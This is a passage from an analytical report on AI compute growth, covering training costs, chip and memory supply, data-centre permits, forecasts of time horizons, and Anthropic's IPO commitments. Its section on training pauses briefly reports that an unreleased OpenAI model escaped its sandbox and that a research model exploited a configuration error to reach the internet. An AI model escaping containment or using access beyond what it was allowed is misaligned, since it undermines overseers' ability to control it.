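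The lead times apply to a company's total compute, so a developer can also enlarge its biggest run by taking chips from other uses. OpenAI has considerable room to do this, since Astra's chips equalled about a seventh of the company's capacity at the end of 2025. But ten times as many chips would have exceeded that entire capacity, so making a run ten times larger without making it longer still requires new hardware.

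### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how this trend would change if compute grew more slowly.

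In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is the quality of algorithms and C is training compute. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. E is experiment compute, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. When training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the result is:

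growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent and algorithms stay the same. If ε is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to check whether ε is constant. The relationship between training compute and time horizon was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with ε at about 0.45. At that value, ten times more training compute with the same algorithms would lengthen the time horizon about 2.8-fold. A model that reliably handles one-day tasks would then handle tasks of nearly three days, which is useful but well short of the months some research projects take.

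OpenAI's total research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons, so a tenfold increase in that total accompanied a roughly tenfold increase in the horizon. In the model, making only the final training run ten times larger would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 2.8, and the rest of the increase comes from better algorithms found with the additional experiment compute.

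Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

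The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a software feedback loop. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, because halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent. Adding AI researchers could make a large difference if they can substitute for experiments, but Whitfill's study with Wu could not settle whether they can.

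The test of ε is also limited. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text. After Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the fit improved but some flattening remained. If the flattening is real, a slowdown would delay one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

Progress in 2026 has probably run ahead of the trend the projections started from. If the best models could complete tasks of 12 to 24 hours by July, as Wiblin reported, a doubling every seven months would bring them to about 170 hours, or one working month, during 2028. Starting from a higher level would shorten the projected delays, because less of the progress would have to come after compute growth slowed.

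### Limits that money cannot quickly remove

#### Permits and grid connections

Texas, where OpenAI trained Astra, imposed two pauses on data centres in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects seeking a grid connection. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, responded by pausing its first joint study of large power users and its approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

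The permit pause ended on 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and state regulators plan to discuss them a week later. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised to keep data-centre approvals on hold until lawmakers pass new rules, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

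The queue for grid connections in Texas overstates demand. Companies have requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, but the state's chief utility regulator expects much of this never to materialize. ERCOT, the grid operator, has provisionally placed 66.4 gigawatts of projects in its top tier, which would still be enough for 13 campuses of 5 gigawatts each.

Political resistance has also reached Virginia. In 2024, Epoch AI cited the north of the state, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, as evidence that local capacity could double to about 10 gigawatts by 2030. In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Developers can avoid some grid delays by building their own power plants, as Chevron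 is doing for a Microsoft project in Texas. Abilene was mostly complete before the restrictions began, so they threaten the sites planned for 2028 more than those that could supply a training run in 2027.

#### Memory chips

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type of memory made in the same factories as ordinary computer memory. Samsung has already allocated all its 2027 output of HBM4, the latest generation, and expects the shortage to worsen that year and continue into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix, another leading manufacturer, expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. It has signed long-term contracts for more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports that one of the company's new plants,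 costing $13 billion, will not open until 2030.

These companies profit from high prices, so they have a reason to talk up future demand. TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) makes this point but still finds a basis for the forecast. The long-term contracts are better evidence, since customers who expected plentiful supply would have little reason to commit years ahead.

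Output can still grow during a shortage. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) cites a Samsung executive who said that high-bandwidth memory could rise from 20 to nearly 30 per cent of production of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, in 2027. That alone would increase its output by about half. At that pace, output would take nearly six years to rise tenfold. A single developer can increase its compute faster by buying a larger share or using chips that do more arithmetic with the same memory. The largest companies can also sign contracts early, so the shortage will probably be harder on their smaller rivals.

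#### Training pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 for safety reasons. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company fixed the flaws it found, restricted internet access, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began.

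On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). The delay is still in effect. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

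A six-week delay would lengthen even the fastest tenfold increase, which takes 1.4 years, by only about 8 per cent. It may still matter a great deal between competitors, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also wants a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and let a regulator ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. Such a law could cause a longer delay than any of the 2026 pauses, depending on how long the assessments took, but for now it is only a proposal.

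## What limits smaller experiments: money or the size of data centres

Most AI research uses runs far too small to need new data centres. The largest data centre a company can use limits the size of its largest training run, because all the chips have to work together on one model. An experiment with a ten-thousandth of that compute fits on a small part of the hardware that companies already own or rent, so the number of such experiments should depend on the research budget. If so, researchers can keep improving algorithms while they wait for the next tenfold increase in training compute, and their improvements might even make that increase unnecessary.

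### The price of an experiment

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

An experiment of 10^23 FLOP uses about a third of the compute behind GPT-3. At 40 per cent utilisation (the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves), an H100 delivers 4×10^14 FLOP per second, so the experiment takes about 70,000 GPU-hours. A thousand chips would finish it in three days, and at $2.50 per GPU-hour it would cost about $175,000.

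Actual prices in late 2026 are somewhat higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. The experiment would cost about $190,000 at the first price and $245,000 at the second. Newer chips would not lower the cost. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.52 an hour in late November and the H100 at $2.95. The B200 does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H100 for 3.2 times the price.

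Utilisation may matter more than the hourly price. Denain and Wu assume that the Chinese companies they studied achieve 15 to 35 per cent utilisation in pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating attempts. At 10 per cent, the same experiment would cost about $760,000.

The next table uses 40 per cent utilisation and the October price of $2.74.

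| Experiment (FLOP) | Share of a 10^27 run | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1/1,000,000 | 1 | $1,900 |
| 10^22 | 1/100,000 | 10 | $19,000 |
| 10^23 | 1/10,000 | 96 | $190,000 |
| 10^24 | 1/1,000 | 960 | $1.9 million |
| 10^25 | 1/100 | 9,600 | $19 million |
| 10^26 | 1/10 | 96,000 | $190 million |

Ten thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10^27 FLOP, but they could run at different sites and months apart. The size of the data centre starts to matter for the larger experiments, near the bottom of the table. An experiment of 10^26 FLOP would occupy almost 100,000 H100s for a month, nearly as many as xAI had in the cluster that trained Grok 3.

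### What published innovations needed

Many of the ideas behind today's models came from small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models because they were among the best open ones and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he estimated from the original paper the total compute for all the models the researchers had trained, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined peak speed of their hardware.

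The experiments that introduced the transformer in 2017 took about 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could now do that much arithmetic in 28 hours, for about $76. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP. Most of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check them with a short test instead of training a whole model.

Barnett then calculated that about half of the innovations would have been possible if compute had been capped at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Capping hardware at the equivalent of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concluded that such caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

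Adding up his figures for individual papers gives about 1.5×10^24 FLOP for all the reported experiments behind the 36 innovations, less than a six-hundredth of a 10^27 FLOP run. At October's price, renting H100s for all of them would cost about $2.8 million. The most expensive innovation, a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85×10^23 FLOP, or about $730,000.

The result for eight H100s is less reliable than the result for total compute because Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, including ten of the twelve that took more than 10^22 FLOP. Eight H100s would need about a year to run an experiment of 10^23 FLOP, so some of those 13 would probably have been impractical under the cap.

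Experiments have also become more expensive. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of compute, the total compute used to develop a typical one grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing a typical innovation roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP to develop in 2028. That is about $1.9 million at October's price, which a large company can easily afford but many university groups cannot.

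The most important omission is failed experiments. Papers mostly describe what worked, so Barnett calls his totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The innovations could have required less, because researchers with fewer chips could have run smaller tests and stopped unpromising ones sooner. He also leaves out later tests in larger models, the earlier research each idea built on, whatever companies keep secret, and methods for the stages after pretraining. The last omission matters more now than it did in 2025, because reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute.

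### How large laboratories divide their compute

Company spending gives an idea of how much the published experiments leave out. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of that went to final runs. The company spent another $1.8 billion on inference. Journalists reported these totals from documents that OpenAI showed investors. For every model except GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final run from the model's likely training compute.

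That share is uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the largest of the models, Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for each H100. Even if all three were at the top of their ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, and OpenAI would still have spent most of the $5 billion on other work.

If final runs took about $500 million, the remaining $4.5 billion could have paid for about 32,000 experiments of 10^23 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour, a typical price at the time. Together, those experiments would have used more than 2,000 times the compute reported for all of Barnett's innovations. OpenAI certainly ran fewer, because the money also paid for generating training data and for models it never released, and chips often sit idle between experiments. Even so, the difference suggests that finding a good idea takes far more compute than demonstrating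 it in a paper, either because most ideas fail or because companies test the promising ones in much larger models.

Smaller companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu used stock-market filings to estimate that final runs took 22.6 per cent of research and training compute spending at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, which is also Chinese. They expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to test it.

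The most recent figures are for Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27 per cent of this went to serving paying customers, and perhaps another 7 per cent to free access to its Claude models. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. The filing doesn't separate final training runs from experiments, so the 2024 estimate for OpenAI is still the best guide to that split at a leading company.

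Anthropic draws on one pool of compute for all these purposes, and says it has consistently had less than its customers wanted. An experiment can therefore cost it far more than the rental price of the chips. In that half-year, the company earned about $6.80 for each dollar of compute it spent on serving customers. If extra capacity had earned as much, an experiment that used $190,000 of compute would have cost about $1.3 million in lost sales. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the customers it could not serve may have brought in less than average per dollar of compute. Still, Anthropic accepts some such loss on two-thirds of its compute, so it evidently expects a great deal from research.

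### What universities and small companies can afford

ASU Research Computing's *Rates and Services Pricing Card* lists a server with four H100s at about $154,000, as of September 2025. Arizona State University's researchers could buy the server for less than it costs to rent chips for one experiment of 10^23 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, the server would take about two years to run that experiment, but it could finish one of 10^21 FLOP every week. Buying it would be cheaper than renting four H100s at October's price after about 19 months of constant use, not counting electricity and maintenance.

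A machine like this is enough for some important work. Universities produced seven of the 36 innovations that Barnett listed, and six of the seven took less than 10^21 FLOP. The six include byte-pair encoding, a common way to split text into tokens, and FlashAttention, which speeds up one of the transformer's central operations. The seventh, which concerned training on high-quality data, took 1.25×10^23 FLOP.

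Some experiments that use little total compute still need a lot of hardware. One of the six low-compute innovations, a way to divide very long texts among many chips, used hardware with the peak speed of about 400 H100s. A university with a single server could have afforded the total compute but could not have run the test on that server.

Small companies can do considerably more. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and training compute in the year to September 2025, about $109 million of it on something other than final runs. At October's price, that $109 million would pay for nearly 600 experiments of 10^23 FLOP. A group that cannot afford to pretrain a good model can also download an open one and study the later stages of training, where it may still learn something about a capable model from a small run.

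Neither a university nor a company like MiniMax can easily test its ideas near the frontier. A single run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million, which is more than a tenth of MiniMax's annual compute budget and roughly the price of 120 of Arizona State's servers.

### Whether the chips are available

In early 2026, researchers with money could not always find chips to rent. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that providers had sold out of on-demand rentals for every type of GPU. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

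Prices did not rise enough to balance supply and demand when on-demand chips were sold out from February to April 2026. In the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the overall H100 index was $2.80 in March, almost the same as in July 2025. Providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so many customers found no chips instead of expensive ones. For someone without a contract, money was not the limit in those months.

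Contract length is another obstacle. The three-day experiment assumes that someone will rent out 1,000 chips for three days, but SemiAnalysis found that most large providers want a commitment of at least a year. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year would cost about $21 million at the March price, enough for 126 such experiments in succession. A smaller group could rent 64 chips for $1.3 million, but it would have to pay for enough time to run eight experiments of about six and a half weeks each, even if it wanted only one.

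The market has since become easier for buyers of small amounts of computing power. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the price of renting a B300, another Blackwell chip, fell 7 per cent in November to $7.19 an hour. New American export rules had left data centres in Asia with capacity they had planned to rent to Chinese companies, so they were offering it to American ones. The price was still more than 50 per cent higher than a year earlier.

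SpaceX, which rents out GPUs on a large scale, also cut its prices. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that the rate for its smaller Blackwell clusters fell from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The company was also looking for a tenant for about 50,000 H200s, at about $5 an hour, because Anthropic had reportedly decided not to renew its lease.

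Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports Musk's comment that prices are falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising significantly for large, well-connected ones. He sells the large clusters, so he has an interest in saying that they are scarce. If he is right, small experiments and frontier runs now depend on partly separate markets. An experiment of 10^23 FLOP could use the cheaper market because it needs 1,000 chips at most, whereas Astra's run needed more than 100,000.

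Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Much of it is used for other work, but new firms match unused chips with buyers. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes one such firm, Ornn, which finds capacity for startups that will pay for short contracts. Two investors told Newcomer that they had turned down deals in this business partly because the compute shortage might not last.

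For the largest companies, a shortage of computing capacity limits the total number of experiments more than it limits any single experiment. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic attributes its recent revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. When it runs short, it rents more chips at a higher price. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, but much of that hardware will arrive years later. A large increase in its research budget today would therefore buy few extra experiments this month.

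Chinese companies can only partly overcome limits on their access to chips by paying more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Nvidia has told its cloud partners that non-Chinese firms must receive at least 51 per cent of their services. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. A company might pay nearly five times the normal price for a few racks to run experiments, but it could hardly pay that for the many racks a frontier training run needs.

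### Whether small results hold at large scale

Small experiments are of limited use if their results do not apply to larger models. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute, so a small test would have underestimated it. Other methods may help a small model but not a large one. Barnett notes that checking an innovation at scale may take much more compute than developing it, and that only some of the papers he studied included such a check.

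Companies can limit this cost by testing fewer ideas at each larger size. Suppose a company tries 100 ideas at 10^23 FLOP, then the best ten at 10^24 and the best one at 10^25. Each stage costs about $19 million at October's price, for a total of $57 million. Testing all 100 ideas at 10^25 FLOP would cost $1.9 billion. The cheaper procedure works only if the best idea at large scale is already among the top ten at small scale. Otherwise, the company will discard that idea at the first stage without learning how well it works at large scale.

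Methods for making many chips work together are harder to test in small experiments, because the difficulty depends more on the number of chips than on the amount of arithmetic. One method on Barnett's list took almost no FLOP but used hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s. Someone with a research budget could rent that much. But some faults may appear only when hundreds of thousands of GPUs train one model together, so engineers may not discover them until a data centre that large exists.

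For other methods, the limit depends on how close in size the last test must be to the planned run. A company preparing a run of 10^28 FLOP could test a method at 1 per cent of that size on Astra's training hardware in about 12 days. A test at 10 per cent would take as much compute as Astra and occupy the same hardware for 116 days. If only tests that large are informative, as Whitfill and Wu assumed in their more pessimistic estimate, a company can try very few ideas a year in its largest data centre, and a larger research budget will not help until the company has more sites of that size.

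## How public timelines shape investment in compute

Companies pay for data centres years before anyone knows what the models trained there will be able to do, so investors have to act on expectations, which public forecasts help to form. If a prominent researcher or executive says that transformative AI is near and needs far more compute, the forecast can attract money for larger training runs. The results of those runs then make the forecast more or less credible.

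| Step | Why it might happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast raises expected returns | The owner of the first transformative AI could earn an enormous income | Competition passes the gains to customers, or share prices already include them |
| Capital follows | Investors accept years of losses for a chance of a very large return | Interest rates rise, lenders grow cautious, or investors come to expect a cheaper method |
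| Companies make larger training runs | Money buys chips, buildings and power | Construction takes too long, or companies use the chips for customers and experiments |
| Results change the forecast | A much better model makes the forecast more credible | The results are compatible with both optimism and doubt |

A small change in expectations can determine whether a company invests in compute. Suppose a cluster would cost $55 billion, roughly the price of the chips for a run of 10^28 FLOP, and the company expects ordinary sales to return $45 billion, leaving a loss of $10 billion. If the cluster would bring in another $1 trillion by producing transformative AI, a 1 per cent chance of success would cover that loss on average. A forecast that raises the company's estimate from 0.5 to 2 per cent would therefore make the cluster worth building. Nobody can measure such small probabilities for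 an event that has never happened, so a persuasive forecast can have a lot of influence.

Companies may also spend heavily without believing the forecast. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reporting for The New York Times, attribute the construction boom mainly to confidence in scaling laws. But they also quote the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who calls the boom an arms race in which a company that does not invest admits defeat. A company that thinks transformative AI is unlikely may still match its rivals' spending, because having too little compute if the rivals are right could be worse for it than having too much if they are wrong.

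The last step is a weak check on the others. People who believed in scaling had a reasonable excuse for GPT-4.5's disappointing reception, and Astra's success did not show how much the larger run had contributed. If a forecast does not specify what a 10^28 FLOP model should be able to do, almost no result can refute it or the case for building the next data centre.

### Moore's law as a precedent

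Since the 1990s, sociologists have studied how expectations shape technology. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once enough companies, funders and researchers accept that something will be possible by a certain date, each has to work towards it or risk falling behind.

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that came true partly because so many companies planned around it. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. From the early 1990s, American chip companies turned the trend into a shared roadmap, which set out what each generation of chips would require and when. A company that made lenses for chip factories could then work for years on a better lens,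 confident that its customers would need it on schedule.

Doubling chip density was expensive, even though the industry believed the doublings would continue. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry could pay for the doublings because customers bought every generation of chips.

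Forecasts about AI can coordinate the supply of compute much as Moore's law coordinated the chip industry. Memory makers, power companies and chip designers need to know years ahead how much AI companies will buy. However, Moore's law predicted something engineers could count, and each doubling was useful by itself, whereas nobody can measure transformative AI in advance. If everyone plans for a training run of 10^28 FLOP, it will probably happen, but their plans don't change how much compute transformative AI requires.

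### Two influential forecasts

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the clearest case of a forecast that led directly to investment. The essay, published in June 2024, argued that AI might do the work of a researcher by 2027. It also predicted that the world would be investing $1 trillion a year in AI by then, and that a single training cluster might cost more than $1 trillion by 2030. Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund with the same name. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund bought shares in companies that make chips or supply power and infrastructure, and a stake in Anthropic.

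It is harder to show that the essay affected how much compute anyone built. Goldman Sachs projects that five large American companies will spend about $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, as Satariano and colleagues report. The fund's reported $1.5 billion is 0.2 per cent of that, and buying existing shares does not by itself pay for a data centre. In March 2024, three months before the essay came out, journalists reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer, so Aschenbrenner was partly describing what companies already intended to do. He may have persuaded other investors to pay for it, but nobody has measured this.

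*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has been less directly connected to investment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander and three others as a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The company trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and builds data centres that can support a 10^28 FLOP run. It then uses its models to speed up AI research, and superhuman AI follows within about two years. The scenario includes the next tenfold increase in training compute, but most of the later progress comes from automated research.

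Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant the scenario AI 2027 as a warning, and in one of its two endings AI kills everyone. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. A reader who finds the scenario convincing could buy shares in chip companies or campaign for a law against large training runs, so even a widely believed forecast has no predictable effect on investment.

The timing of the boom is also evidence against a simple link between public timelines and spending. Wiblin recalled that many people in the industry were pessimistic about useful agents in late 2025. Spending by the five companies still rose from roughly $400 billion in 2025 to a projected $750 billion in 2026. Some of that increase may be a response to the better agents that appeared in the winter, but if public timelines controlled investment closely, the earlier pessimism should have caused at least a pause.

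### Anthropic's filing

Companies that sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. Reuters described the draft in late September, and Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

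The draft contains a forecast of transformative AI in nearly the sense used here. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports Anthropic's argument that AI will change the global economy far more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did. Anthropic also told investors that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply and be "limited principally by the availability of compute", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

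Anthropic was explaining why it could not serve more customers, which depends on total computing capacity, but that phrase is easy to misread as a claim about training. The public filing similarly states that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available. Neither statement is an estimate of how much training compute transformative AI would need. A company could be severely short of chips for its customers even if transformative AI needed less than 10^27 FLOP of training compute.

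Anthropic's research plans come closer to a bet on transformative AI. The newsletter thezvi concludes from the company's S-1 that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. It also finds that Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. This caution is unsurprising because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus but not over an optimistic essay. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company's warning that it cannot assure investors of the benefits it expects.

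#### Why the totals differ

Reports of how much Anthropic has promised to spend range from about $500 billion to $900 billion. Much of the difference comes from what each total includes. Anthropic left its total blank in the October filing and added it in an amendment on 2 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) includes a slightly higher figure that Anthropic gave on 10 November.

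| Total | Basis | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft | Deals with six partners over about a decade | CNA |
| $782–807 billion | Public filing, 26 October | Every deal the filing names, with maximum amounts and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment, 2 November | Purchases and leases, nearly all for compute | The Tech Portal |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment, 10 November | The same, with payments running to 2045 | Observer |

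The $518 billion consists of $161.2 billion in chip leases arranged with Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for the chip designer AMD. Anthropic can cancel most of the xAI deal on 90 days' notice, and the AMD amount is only expected. The other four deals total about $414 billion, which matches Reuters' statement that Anthropic owes roughly 80 per cent of the $518 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

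Tom's Hardware added up the deals in the public filing and got at least $264 billion more. Nearly half of the difference is the low estimate of $125 billion for Google's chips to be delivered between 2028 and 2031; the high estimate is $150 billion. Contracts with two smaller suppliers, Nscale and Lambda, add $86 billion, and the maximum for Musk's company rises by $36 billion. Larger amounts for Microsoft and Google make up the rest.

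The amended totals are Anthropic's own and cover a longer period. They exclude $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Two other articles break down the October filing differently. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* adds reserved capacity to $417 billion of agreements, while NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* counts more than $600 billion in existing commitments and up to $150 billion still under negotiation.

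The rise from $518 billion to $900.9 billion does not show that Anthropic nearly doubled its bet within six weeks. Annual payments are a better measure of the bet's size than any of these totals. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and about half of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030.

#### How the sale went

Anthropic has completed its Nasdaq IPO. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, which valued the shares outstanding at about $1.1 trillion. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, and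 a private sale to six technology companies raised another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal.

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They fell below the $83 offer price on 24 November, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. The German article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) gives a close of $82.79 the next day and puts the public sale at about $93.5 billion after banks used their option to buy more shares. The price later recovered to $109.88, according to AskTraders' *Anthropic Shares Trade 32% Above $83 IPO Price*.

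Investors' estimates changed by hundreds of billions of dollars within weeks, and the reported reasons were Anthropic's accounts and a falling market. Opinions about the date of transformative AI changed much less, so the share price is a poor measure of what investors believe about timelines.

### Evidence from markets

#### Nvidia and DeepSeek

The sharpest market reaction to a claim about compute came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. Investors apparently concluded that AI companies might need far fewer chips.

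The January 2025 fall in chip stocks shows that beliefs about the need for compute affect the value of companies that supply it. It is weaker evidence about transformative AI, because cheaper training would also reduce chip sales to companies that only wanted better chatbots. DeepSeek had published its training cost a month earlier, in December 2024, so investors were probably reacting to the sudden publicity as much as to the information.

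Within two weeks of Nvidia's fall in value, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both more than in the previous year. Nvidia regained its lost value by the summer. One explanation is that cheaper AI attracts enough new use to raise total demand for chips. Another is that large companies expected to combine DeepSeek's methods with more compute.

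#### Interest rates

Share prices are hard to interpret because they depend on who will profit from AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed interest rates as a better test in 2023 and developed the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They start from a standard formula:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk that everyone dies, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect to die, so both beliefs should push real interest rates up.

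With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent, the level in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, gives 31 per cent. Long-term real rates in the United States were under 2 per cent in 2023. Chow and his co-authors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within about 30 years.

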